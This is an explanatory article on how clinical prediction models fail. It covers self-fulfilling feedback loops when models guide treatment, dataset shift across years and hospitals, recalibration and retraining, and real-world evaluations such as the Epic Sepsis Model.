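The radiotherapy example belongs in the last row and the fast-breathing alerts in the first. In this setting, a model's accuracy on old records does not show that using it will help patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if doctors treat the patients the model predicts will do well, and the treatment lowers no patient's chance of a good outcome, the AUROC cannot fall after the model is adopted, however accurate it was before.

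They also ran a numerical experiment to see whether harmful models with a rising AUROC arise only under extreme conditions. Such models appeared across a range of ordinary treatment effects, even when the treatment worked about equally well in both groups, and some gained more than 0.1 in AUROC. The main limitation is that the setting has only one yes-or-no feature and an old policy that ignored it. Real hospitals usually treat some patients of every kind, so a hospital can't look up its own case in the table.

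Calibration would reveal the harm in the radiotherapy example at first, because the model predicts 40% survival for fast tumours and only 20% of those patients survive. But the obvious response is to conclude that the model is too optimistic and retrain it. The retrained model would predict 20%, with good calibration and an AUROC of 0.71, so neither measure would reveal the harm.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes the same sequence for ECMO, which supports the heart and lungs. In its hypothetical example, a model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO only when predicted survival is above 10%, so the patient does not receive it and dies. After retraining on such cases, the model predicts even lower survival for transplant patients.

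Only one of the two kinds of feedback loop corrects itself. In the fast-breathing example, the events return when the alerts stop, and after a bad year the new data correct the underestimate. The ECMO estimate stays low even if the treatment has improved since 2020, because once the hospital stops offering ECMO to transplant patients, none of them can survive on it and raise the estimate.

Some of those patients would have died on ECMO too. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from predictions that change only how it comes about, and argues that both kinds make it harder for doctors to learn. If a patient dies after doctors withhold treatment, the death looks the same whether the forecast was right or wrong.

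Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated repeated rounds of this loop. They used 31,269 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital between 1996 and 2019, about 10% of which ended in death. In their simulation, a doctor who believes a wrong prediction of death gives the patient palliative care, and the patient dies, so the record shows a death for someone who would have survived. When the model wrongly predicts survival, the patient still dies, so the record does not change.

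The researchers set the first model's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 20% of survivors, and reset it after every update to keep that rate on the accumulated records. In one test, they updated a logistic regression about 50 times. Its AUROC on untouched test patients stayed stable, but it wrongly flagged a growing share of the survivors among them, and its calibration got worse. The false deaths had raised the risk estimates for all patients without changing their ranking much, and AUROC measures only ranking.

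Another test compared models over successive years. Among models that used many decision trees, one trained on the first two years and never updated did much worse than one updated every year on clean records. But it did better than the one whose updates included the false deaths.

Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis. Of 1,000 patients, 100 would die, and the first model wrongly flags 180 of the 900 who would survive. If doctors believe every prediction, all 180 die too, and mortality rises from 10% to 28%, an increase any hospital would notice. The simulation shows how the loop works and why AUROC can fail to detect it, but a real loop would probably be smaller and harder to notice.

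### Ways to retrain on altered records

The choice of data for an update affects how quickly errors build up. In Adam and colleagues' simulation, the false positive rate rose fastest when each update used only the newest batch of patients. Refitting on the past year alone was also among the worst methods, although researchers who had previously studied the same hospital recommended it because it adapts quickly when the record system changes. Refitting on all the data, including records from before the model's introduction, slowed the rise. Old records therefore help protect a model against feedback, but they also preserve outdated practice.

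Another option is to leave out the patients whose outcomes the model may have changed. Adam and colleagues compared three ways of doing this. Dropping every new patient whom the model had flagged worked best and came close to an ideal method that removes only the false deaths. Dropping recorded deaths at random until the death rate returned to its old level worked nearly as well. Dropping the recorded deaths about which the model was least confident did worse than random dropping. The first method worked well partly because of this data set, since it improved the AUROC even without a feedback loop. Dropping all flagged patients also means that the model learns nothing new about high-risk patients, for whom a hospital most needs it.

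*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) proposes a milder version, which gives less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. It also suggests learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. These patients show what treatment can achieve, but doctors probably chose them because they seemed stronger than their scores suggested. Without a record of those reasons, the model would overestimate how well other patients would do.

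Both proposals require the hospital to know which predictions influenced which decisions. An ordinary health record may show that a patient received antibiotics at 3 p.m., but not whether an alert prompted them. ACP Internist reports that Vaid and colleagues want hospitals to track how and when predictions affect decisions, because most of the suggested remedies depend on this information. They also warn that health records may not be suitable for training models at all.

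The false positive rate also rose more slowly when the simulated doctors followed only some of the model's predictions. Adam and colleagues tried a rule under which doctors trusted the model less as its false positive rate on the original training patients increased. This worked for one type of model but not for another, whose threshold rose so much after updates that it made fewer errors on the old patients, so the doctors trusted it more. The rule is also hard to apply outside a simulation because doctors cannot see a model's error rate on clean data.

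To detect a loop, Adam and colleagues suggest comparing the share of recorded deaths that the model had flagged before and after its introduction. A significant rise is a warning sign, although most hospitals would see it as an improvement. With 1,000 training patients, the test needed 20 new patients when the model wrongly flagged 20% of survivors, and 440 when it wrongly flagged 5%. With 100 training patients and a starting rate of 20%, the test needed 30 new patients, but by then the false positive rate had reached 46%. These numbers rest on the extreme assumption that every trusted error becomes a death, so a milder loop would take longer to detect. The test also detects only loops that raise the flagged share. It would miss the one in the fast-breathing example, where the share of deteriorations that the model flagged falls from 53% to 31%.

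Deliberately varying care would solve the underlying problem, because some patients with poor forecasts would still get treatment and some with high scores would not trigger an alert. Adam and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal from software engineering to add some randomness to a system's decisions, but they reject it for hospitals, arguing that clinicians would not trust a model that gave inconsistent predictions for similar patients.

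That objection does not apply if random assignment determines which clinicians see the model's predictions and the predictions stay the same. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend this design, called a cluster randomised trial, as the best way to find out whether using a model is safe. It would also help with retraining, because the patients of clinicians without access would provide up-to-date records that the model had not affected, as long as the two groups of clinicians did not treat the same patients.

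## Hospital records compared across years and hospitals

Because researchers cannot rerun a hospital's past under a different treatment policy, they train a model on earlier patients and test it on later ones, as Wiens and colleagues did for hospital infections, or train it at one hospital and test it at another. The changes between the two sets of records really happened, so the measured loss of accuracy does not depend on rules the researchers invented. But treatment, testing, coding and patients often change together, and the records rarely show which change caused the loss.

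Lasko and colleagues trace the problem to 1961, when Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, for congenital heart defects. The model failed on outside data, and other researchers who used data from three sites had the same trouble.

### Stable rankings and drifting probabilities

In 2017 Davis, Lasko and colleagues published a study of models that predict acute kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals. According to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, they trained several kinds of model on patients admitted in 2003 and tested them on similar patients admitted up to 2012. AUROC stayed at about 0.75. Calibration worsened in every model, because the models increasingly overestimated risk as the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. Over the same years the patients became older, more of them had cancer or diabetes, and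 prescriptions for various drugs increased.

*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a thesis that also uses veterans' records, compared seven types of model for predicting kidney injury and death within 30 days of admission. All seven kept their ability to rank patients by risk but lost calibration. Random forests, which average many decision trees, and neural networks drifted less than most regressions. For the mortality models, the thesis links the differences in drift between types to changes in the mix of patients. The types of kidney injury model diverged when the associations between the features and the outcome changed. A new treatment policy would change those associations because it changes what happens to patients whose records look the same, but a change in testing for kidney injury would also change them.

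The drift was larger in heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports results for EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after a heart operation, from 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, the average predicted death rate rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the actual rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The recorded risk factors indicated sicker patients, yet fewer died. Better surgery and aftercare would produce this pattern. More thorough recording of risk factors could account for part of it, because it raises the predictions even when patients are no sicker.

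Calibration can fail in the same way when a model moves to another hospital. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* describes a random forest that predicts which thyroid cancers will resist treatment with radioactive iodine. In patients from a second site, its AUROC was close to 0.90, but only 61 cancers resisted treatment for every 100 it predicted. Its calibration slope was 0.304, while the ideal is 1. A lower slope means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low.

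Some studies find no drift, but a small study can easily miss it. *Validation of a predictive model for hospital-acquired acute kidney injury* (2023) concludes that a model remained accurate through successive variants of covid-19. The calibration index, which is zero for perfect calibration, was 0.02 in the original patients and 0.12 in the Omicron period. The difference was not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the Omicron figure ran from 0.04 to 0.47, which is too wide to show that calibration held.

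### A hospital changes its record system

The largest fall in AUROC in this literature came from a change of software. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) used MIMIC-III, an intensive care database from a Boston hospital. The public version disguises treatment dates to protect patients' privacy, so earlier studies had mixed patients from all years. Nestor and colleagues got permission to use the true years. They used first-day data from 21,877 first intensive care stays between 2001 and 2012 to predict whether each patient would die in the unit.

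In 2008 the hospital replaced its record system. The old system stored heart rate under code 211 and the new one under code 220045, so a model trained on the old codes received no heart rate for new patients, even though nurses still measured it. The researchers compared models that used the 181 raw codes with models that used 68 groups they had drawn up with expert knowledge. One group combined both heart rate codes, and another combined several kinds of glucose test. They retrained each model every year on all earlier data and tested it on the following year. The table gives the average AUROC over the test years and the largest fall from the first test year, 2003.

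| Model | Average, raw codes | Average, grouped codes | Largest fall, raw codes | Largest fall, grouped codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Neural network for sequences (LSTM) | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Neural network that allows for missing data (GRU-D) | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Most of the loss disappeared once the researchers matched the old codes to the new ones, so most of it came from the change in coding rather than from treatment. The random forest's AUROC still fell by 0.06, which reflects everything else that changed in ten years, including treatment, test ordering and the mix of patients, as well as chance. That is a fairly small fall for a decade, but it doesn't rule out a loss of calibration. The veterans' models lost calibration over a similar period with hardly any change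 in AUROC.

Automatic methods did not perform as well as the hand-made groups. Compressing the raw codes with a standard statistical technique gave worse results than leaving them unchanged. Grouping the codes by matching their names to a medical vocabulary helped two of the four model types somewhat. Nestor and colleagues also repeated the usual test that ignores dates. With raw codes, the random forest's AUROC was 0.82 on this test and 0.76 on the test that kept the years in order. With grouped codes, the figures were 0.86 and 0.85.

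Later records from the same hospital contain a similar break. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, studied 239,246 admissions between 2008 and 2019. About 3% of the admissions ended in death, and that rate hardly changed. They trained a separate model on each year and tested it on all twelve. Performance shifted around 2014, and the models did best on years from the same side of that shift as their training year. The main cause was the switch from the ninth to the tenth version of the International Classification of Diseases, which hospitals use to code diagnoses and procedures. The switch increased the number of codes from about 13,000 to 68,000.

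The break remained even though the researchers had already grouped both versions into common chapters. Grouping probably worked better for Nestor and colleagues because a heart rate is the same quantity under any code, whereas the new classification moved some procedures and diagnoses to different chapters. The public data place each admission only within a three-year period, so the dating is approximate, but the conclusions held when Fernández-Narro and colleagues used the three-year groups. A bigger weakness is that the features were diagnosis and procedure codes for the whole admission. Hospitals usually finalise these at discharge, so a doctor could not have received the model's prediction in time to act on it.

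### Detecting a shift before the outcomes are known

A hospital that waits for outcomes may be late to notice that a model is failing. If the model predicts death within two weeks, the hospital must wait two weeks to check each prediction, and deaths are rare enough that a clear change in performance can take much longer to emerge. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested a method that needs no outcomes from new patients. They used the records of 143,049 patients on the general medicine wards of seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to August 2020. Their neural network used 91 features, such as laboratory tests, transfusions and imaging reports, to predict death in hospital within two weeks, and its predictions were updated daily.

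The method has four steps:

1. Train the model on patients from a reference period or hospital.
2. Run it on reference patients that it was not trained on, and on a sample of new patients.
3. Use a statistical test to compare the two sets of predictions. A very small p-value means that they are unlikely to come from the same distribution.
4. Repeat the test every day on the latest 14 days of patients, to find out when a shift began.

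The researchers chose this combination after comparing several methods on data they had deliberately altered. They then applied it to real differences between patients, hospitals and years. Models trained at academic hospitals transferred to community hospitals without a detectable shift, but models trained at community hospitals did not transfer well to academic hospitals. For patients aged 65 or older, the transfer from community to academic hospitals lowered the AUROC by 0.05.

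The method also detected two changes in test ordering at one hospital, where doctors began to order fewer BNP tests, which help to diagnose heart failure, and fewer D-dimer tests, which help to rule out blood clots. AUROC fell by 0.12 among patients with respiratory disease and, after the BNP change, by 0.26 among patients with diseases of the nervous system. The method detected no shift when two hospitals upgraded to a more sensitive troponin test. It also detected none for the covid-19 pandemic as a whole, although the daily test detected one in April 2020, during the first wave.

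The BNP and D-dimer results are good evidence that a clinical habit can enter a model through its features. The exact effect sizes are less certain, because some diagnosis groups were small and the researchers examined many of them.

The method can detect a new treatment policy only if the policy also changes the features, because it compares predictions, which depend only on the features. In the earlier asthma example, the patients' risk of death more than triples when the hospital changes its policy, but they arrive with the same records and get the same predictions, so the test would miss the change. The method can also flag changes that do little harm, so a hospital still has to check outcomes once they are available.

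### Toronto and two German hospitals

*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) seems at first to contradict the Toronto results. Its researchers built separate models for sepsis, acute kidney injury and delirium (sudden confusion) at two German hospitals, using 189,775 cases from a community hospital and 180,976 from a specialist heart and diabetes centre. The community hospital's models were trained on data from 2009 to 2017 and tested on data from 2018 to 2021. The heart centre's models were trained on data from 2017 and 2018 and tested on data from 2019 to 2021. AUROCs ranged from 0.90 to 0.98, and no model's AUROC differed significantly between any two years, even during the pandemic.

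Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. At the community hospital, the share of patients who set off a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while the share who had sepsis stayed at 1.7%. Even if the alerts had caught every case, only 14% of them would have been correct in 2018 and 10% in 2021. A nurse would have noticed this change, but the AUROC did not reflect it. The researchers think alerts increased because patients' records contained more observations. Calibration also shifted for sepsis and delirium at this hospital, and slightly for sepsis at the heart centre. Subasri and colleagues looked for changes in the predictions and in the AUROC of separate diagnosis groups, which can fall while the overall AUROC stays level.

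The German researchers argue that the models stayed equally useful, since decision curve analysis showed no significant difference between years. This method counts true alerts and subtracts a penalty for false ones, and the alert threshold determines the size of the penalty. Before comparing the years, however, the researchers adjusted the data so that each year had the same share of patients with the condition, which removed one of the changes a hospital would face.

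The labels also differ. The Toronto model predicted a future death from the second day of the stay. The German researchers tested their models at the end of the stay, with all the information collected by then, because diagnosis codes do not show when a condition began. Recognising sepsis from a complete record is much easier than predicting a death, and an AUROC of 0.96 may stay high through changes that would harm a weaker model.

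The way outcomes were labelled may also explain why, in the German study, calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium but not for kidney injury. The researchers identified sepsis and delirium from discharge codes but defined kidney injury by laboratory criteria, and they suspect that coding policies change more often than laboratory criteria. They did not test this explanation, but they ruled out data set size and the share of cases, because reducing either in the kidney data did not produce a shift.

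Clinicians on the German team removed features too closely tied to the outcome, including unrelated laboratory tests that only high-risk patients receive. The Toronto model kept its laboratory features, and its performance fell when doctors ordered fewer tests. Removing those features may partly explain the German models' stability, though nobody has compared the two approaches on the same data. Each German hospital also used a model built from its own records, so the study could not have found the kind of shift that appeared in Toronto between community and academic hospitals.

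Delirium codes were suspiciously rare at the heart centre before 2017, so the German team left those years out of the training data. This was sensible, but it also removed a large shift before they started measuring. The Toronto model was trained on nine years of data.

The two studies are compatible because a model that a hospital trains on its own recent records can keep its overall AUROC over a few years while its alert rate, calibration or accuracy for some patients changes. The German study's corresponding author works for Dedalus, a health software vendor, so an independent replication would be useful.

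### Drift or a faulty first test

A low score on later patients does not always mean that the hospital has changed. Lasko and colleagues divide the causes of failure between sites, where a later year counts as a new site, into two groups. Experimental causes come from the way researchers built or used the model:

- The model learned chance patterns in its training data, which is called overfitting.
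- Its training data contained information that would not be available in use, such as treatment for the condition it was meant to predict.
- The new data define a feature or the outcome differently.
- Its users ask a different question from the one it was trained to answer.

Some differences between hospital records come from the patients and hospitals themselves. The causes of a disease may be more common in one place than in another, and each hospital tests, treats and records in its own way. The Boston heart rate codes are a clear example of a changed definition, and the Toronto test orders are an example of local habit. The pneumonia model was not suited to deciding which patients could safely go home.

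In *Strategies to Mitigate Model Drift of a Machine Learning Prediction Model*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used 150,373 admissions to one hospital in Sichuan, China, from 2019 to 2021. They trained six models on the 2019 data to predict kidney injury in the next 24 hours from three days of data, then tested them on each following half-year. The table shows the AUROC of three of the models.

| Model trained on 2019 | 2019, cross-validation | Early 2020 | Late 2020 | Early 2021 | Late 2021 |
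|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' new neural network | 0.928 | 0.856 | 0.822 | 0.795 | 0.776 |
| Standard recurrent neural network | 0.945 | 0.758 | 0.764 | 0.767 | 0.761 |
| Logistic regression | 0.822 | 0.791 | 0.780 | 0.796 | 0.828 |

Xu and colleagues attribute the falls to drift, especially in models that rely on the order of events in time. The standard recurrent network does not fit that explanation well. Its score fell by 0.187 in the first half-year and then stayed level for the rest of the two years, which suggests that its 2019 score was too high. Overfitting or oversampling could have caused this. The researchers used oversampling, which usually means repeating the rare cases, because kidney injury is uncommon. If they did this before dividing the patients for cross-validation, copies of one patient's record could have been in both the training and the test data.

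The pandemic also began in early 2020 and may have contributed, but the logistic regression lost only 0.031 at the same time. The new network's steady decline looks more like real drift. Among patients who developed kidney injury, the share who had come through the emergency department rose from 27% in 2019 to 52% in 2021. By late 2021 the plain logistic regression had the highest AUROC of all six models, although it had tied with one other for last in the 2019 test.

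Lasko and colleagues know of no experiment that measures how much of models' failure between sites has experimental causes and how much has inherent ones, though they expect inherent causes to explain many cases. The Boston and Sichuan results suggest that part of what researchers report as drift comes from avoidable errors.

### Recalibrating, refitting and retraining

When a model's accuracy has fallen, the smallest repair is recalibration, which keeps the model and adjusts its output. A common version is

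$$\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = a + b\,\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}$$

where *a* raises or lowers all the estimates and *b* makes them more or less extreme. A developer has to estimate only these two numbers, so a fairly small set of recent patients is enough. For EuroSCORE in 2011, setting *b* to 1 and multiplying everyone's odds of death by about 0.35 would bring the average prediction close to the observed 2.8%. A patient with a prediction of 20% would then get about 8%. The order of the patients stays the same whenever *b* is positive, so recalibration cannot improve the AUROC.

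The German researchers used this method, which they call Platt scaling, before their main tests. Their models had overestimated risk, and the adjusted predictions matched the observed rates better. The researchers suggest repeating the step whenever calibration drifts, which would let a hospital avoid retraining the whole model.

Recalibration cannot correct an error that affects only some patients. In the asthma example, the old model predicts about 90 deaths among 1,000 patients after the policy changes, but 103 occur. Raising everyone's odds by about 16% corrects the total. However, the estimated risk for patients with asthma is then 6.6% when their actual risk is 18.5%, and the estimate for everyone else is 10.7% when their actual risk is 9.4%. A hospital that checked only the total would miss these errors.

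Refitting keeps the features and the type of model but re-estimates the weights from newer data. In Sichuan, the new network's AUROC for late 2021 was 0.775 when it was trained only on 2019 data. It rose to 0.835, 0.864 and 0.885 as the researchers added each further half-year of data. The share of kidney injuries it detected rose from 69% to 85%. The logistic regression's AUROC had fallen less without refitting, and refitting raised it less, from 0.828 to 0.853.

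These gains are large, but the refitted models had more than twice as much data, as well as newer data. Xu and colleagues did not test a model trained on an equally large set of old records, so we don't know how much of the gain came from newer data. They also measured calibration by the proportion of cases caught, which does not show whether predicted risks match observed ones. The study therefore cannot show whether refitting repaired calibration.

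Refitting also helps when a model is used at a new hospital. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, a systematic review, describes a random forest with only 20 features that worked moderately well at five Chinese hospitals and better after it was refitted at each one. The review concludes that simple models and local recalibration matter more than a complex design.

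With neural networks, developers can refit only part of the model. Lasko and colleagues describe a system that decided from eye scans which patients needed a specialist. It made errors in 5.5% of cases on the type of scanner used in training and 46% on another type. Its first stage marked the layers of tissue in the scan, and its second judged disease from the marked layers. The developers retrained only the first stage on the new type of scanner, and the error rate there fell to 3%. Lasko and colleagues propose a similar division for health records, with one model that learns a hospital's own routines and another that learns how disease behaves everywhere. They knew of no complete version for records, where the equivalent of a tissue layer is much harder to define.

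In Toronto, Subasri and colleagues updated their model with data from new patients when their detection method found a shift. This worked better than updating at fixed intervals. Updates worked best with the previous 60 days of data, and training for too long made the network lose older patterns.

The study reports that updating the model raised the AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with a model that was never updated. That figure is hard to believe. Even if the updated model had ranked patients perfectly, the old one would have had an AUROC of only 0.56. The study's AUROCs for large diagnosis groups were between 0.75 and 0.87. If the updated model was in that range, the old one had an AUROC between 0.31 and 0.43, which is worse than chance. It is plausible that updating helped, but the size of the gain is probably an error or a result of short periods with few deaths.

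Full retraining means choosing the features, settings and perhaps the type of model again. It can drop a feature that has lost its meaning, but it needs the most data, and the hospital has to test the result as a new model. More data alone may not be enough. In Boston, Nestor and colleagues trained their models from scratch every year, and most of those that used raw codes still did not recover quickly from the change of record system. The exception was the GRU-D network, which began to recover after about two years of new data. Matching the codes by hand prevented most of the loss from the beginning. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (2025), a review of such corrections, treats finding the root cause as a separate step between detecting a decline and correcting it, and the Boston result supports including that step.

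### Why records seldom identify treatment as the cause

None of these studies shows that a change in treatment policy made a model fail. The Toronto study came closest, because it compared periods before and after known changes at particular hospitals, but those were changes in testing. The fall in kidney injury among American veterans could reflect better prevention or fewer blood tests, since doctors diagnose most kidney injury from repeated creatinine measurements and miss cases when they do not repeat the test. The Sichuan study included only patients with at least two creatinine results, so a change in testing habits would have affected both which patients were included and how they were labeled. If a hospital was already using a model, its alerts may also have altered the later records.

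If the records included treatments, a study could test whether the new policy explains the change in the death rate. Researchers would use the old records to estimate the risk under each treatment for each kind of patient. They would then average those risks using the shares of patients who received each treatment in the new records. If the observed death rate matches this new average, 18.5% for the patients with asthma, the new policy is enough to explain the change. Otherwise, something else has changed as well. The calculation needs the same assumptions as a counterfactual model, including no unmeasured confounders. A hospital that kept its old policy over the same years would be a useful comparison.

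Accurate predictions for later patients do not show that a model is free of treatment effects either. If the hospital had kept its old policy, the asthma model would have passed temporal validation every year and still given the wrong risk for a patient a doctor was considering keeping on the ward.

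## Models observed in daily use

Tests on stored records use each patient's completed file, but a model running on a ward has only what staff have entered so far. Clinicians who see the model's scores may also change the care they give. Studies of models in daily use can therefore reveal faults that tests on stored records miss, although these changes in care can distort the results.

### An infection model on live data

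Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured how much accuracy a model loses when it runs on live records instead of stored ones. Using the same method as Wiens and colleagues, they built a model to predict *C. difficile* infection from 175,934 admissions to the University of Michigan's hospital between 2013 and 2017. From July 2020 to June 2021, the model scored every eligible inpatient daily. Only the researchers saw the scores, so the model could not affect care.

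The live year covered 26,864 admissions, 188 of them with an infection. The researchers compared the model's results from that year with its results in a test on stored records from the year before. They also reran the model on the stored version of the live year's admissions once the data had reached the research database. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

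| Data | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20, stored records | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21, stored records | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21, live data | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The live AUROC was 0.011 lower than the previous year's AUROC. The loss came from the way the hospital extracted the data. On the same patients, the live data gave an AUROC 0.016 lower than the stored data. Changes in patients and practice do not explain the loss, because the AUROC on stored records rose by 0.005 between the two years.

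Information took between a day and a week to reach the research database, while the live system supplied it within eight hours. In the meantime, doctors cancel orders and change the dates of prescriptions, and laboratories can take up to a day after a result appears to flag it as abnormal. About 20% of the model's 8,070 features differed between the two sources on more than 1% of patient-days. In the first half of the year, replacing the live record of drugs from earlier admissions with the research database's record raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787. The live system also failed to run on 10 of 356 days. Ötles and colleagues have since replaced drug orders with records of the drugs patients received, which change less.

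The split of the loss between time and data extraction is tentative, because the total loss of 0.011 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.033 to 0.056. The effect on alerts was easier to see. At a threshold set on earlier data, the positive predictive value fell from 3.6% to 2.6%, so false alarms rose from about 27 to about 37 for each true alarm.

Most of the worsening in the Brier score came from the change of year. The researchers describe the model's calibration as fair, but that is hard to accept because giving every patient the same 0.7% risk would have produced a Brier score of about 0.007. The model's predicted risks were far too high to use as probabilities. They could still rank patients, and that ranking held up through a pandemic, three years after the last training data.

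Faulty data connections also affected a model that predicts critical deterioration in a children's intensive care unit. *P-WIN deployment* reports that requests to the hospital's record system failed intermittently during a 90-day test in which clinicians did not see the scores. Only 4% of the model's alerts were correct, but this was significantly better than the unit's existing warning tool.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

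The most closely studied model in daily use predicts sepsis and comes from Epic Systems, which sells health record software to American hospitals. Epic released the model, a logistic regression, in 2018. It calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes. Epic developed it on data from 405,000 patient encounters, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outside researchers had tested it adequately.

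*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 admissions to the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 admissions, or 18%. It caught 843 sepsis cases and missed 1,709. Clinicians had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the patients it caught, so about one flagged admission in 38 offered a chance to improve on existing care.

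Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, it said the threshold was low and suited to a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, while a higher one would give doctors and ward nurses fewer false alarms. Epic also said that the model might have helped the 183 patients and that hospitals need to tune it before use. The threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. Epic is right that a higher threshold would reduce the number of alerts, but it would also have missed more cases than the two thirds missed at 6, and it would not have changed the AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold.

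Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently. Andrew Wong, one of the researchers, told MedCity News (2021) that Epic had trained the model on hospital billing codes and had defined the onset of sepsis as the time the clinician intervened. Another member of the team told Michigan Medicine that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes are an imprecise definition of sepsis and not the one that matters to patients.

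Both parts of Epic's label, the onset time and the billing codes, depend on what hospitals do. If onset is defined as the moment a clinician intervenes, the model learns to predict when clinicians act. Hospitals' use of billing codes changes with financial incentives. The *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, illustrates this with an earlier study. When the US government introduced new sepsis codes and payment categories, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, and the recorded death rate among patients with sepsis fell.

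*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the original model's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in tests at other hospitals. In a comparison of nine hospitals, the model performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan's health policy institute. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients.

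### The alerts switched off in April 2020

The University of Michigan stopped the sepsis model's alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first covid-19 patient, because nurses were getting too many. The best-known account is *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a letter by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, one of whom chaired the hospital committee that made the decision. They call the alerts spurious and attribute them to dataset shift. They say the pandemic changed the patients so much that it fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

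This explanation is plausible because covid-19 causes fever without bacterial infection, but the letter gives no figures and later evidence complicates it. Researchers counted the model's alerts at 24 hospitals, including Michigan's, before and after covid-19 arrived. EHRIntelligence reports that the share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Total daily alerts rose by 43%, according to IHPI's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients after cancelling planned operations.

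The cancellations explain only part of the increase. If a hospital had 100 patients, 9 of whom set off alerts, and lost 35 who would never have done so, the share would rise from 9% to 14% (9 of 65) with no change in the number of alerts. The rest of the increase must have come from patients with higher scores. Those patients may have been sicker, in which case the model was responding correctly, or covid-19 may have resembled sepsis in their records.

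The researchers who counted the alerts leaned towards the first explanation. They told Healthcare IT News, in *Epic-generated sepsis alerts increased during COVID-19, study shows*, that cancelled surgery and sicker patients can explain the larger share. Epic declined to comment to the outlet. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) cites other work in which the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had covid-19, although the number of alerts differed greatly.

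The shutdown is good evidence that a sudden change in patients can make an alert system unworkable within a month. It is weaker evidence that the model had become less accurate, because nobody has reported what share of the April alerts were false. It also provides little evidence about treatment policy, because the one clear change in practice was the cancellation of planned surgery, which changed who was in the hospital.

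### How an order can make a model look early

The 2021 validation counted scores up to the moment when a patient met the definition of sepsis. Doctors often begin treatment before then, so an alert can be early by the definition and still come too late to help. In a hypothetical case:

1. At 2 p.m. a doctor examines a patient with a fever, suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, blood cultures and a test for lactate, which can build up in the blood when organs are short of oxygen.
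2. The orders enter the record. At 2.15 the software recalculates the patient's score. Antibiotics are one of the model's features, and many patients in the training data who received them had sepsis, so the score rises above the threshold and an alert goes out.
3. At 2.55 a laboratory result shows that the patient's kidneys are failing, and the patient now meets the definition of sepsis.
4. A researcher later compares the times and counts the alert as a correct warning, 40 minutes early.

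The alert came 15 minutes after the doctor had acted, and the model's score reflected what the doctor already suspected. Leaving antibiotics out of the features would not fully prevent this, because a lactate result is in the record only if somebody ordered the test.

Kamran and colleagues measured the effect in 77,582 admissions to the Michigan hospital between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They took the highest score in each admission up to a cut-off and repeated the analysis with three different cut-offs.

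| Scores counted | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Until the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Until the first order for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the definition. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order, 5% of flagged patients developed sepsis, the same share as among all patients. Using only the blood culture order as the cutoff lowered the AUROC to 0.53, while using only the order for fluids left it at 0.61. Doctors tend to order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis, so this pattern is consistent with the model relying on their suspicion.

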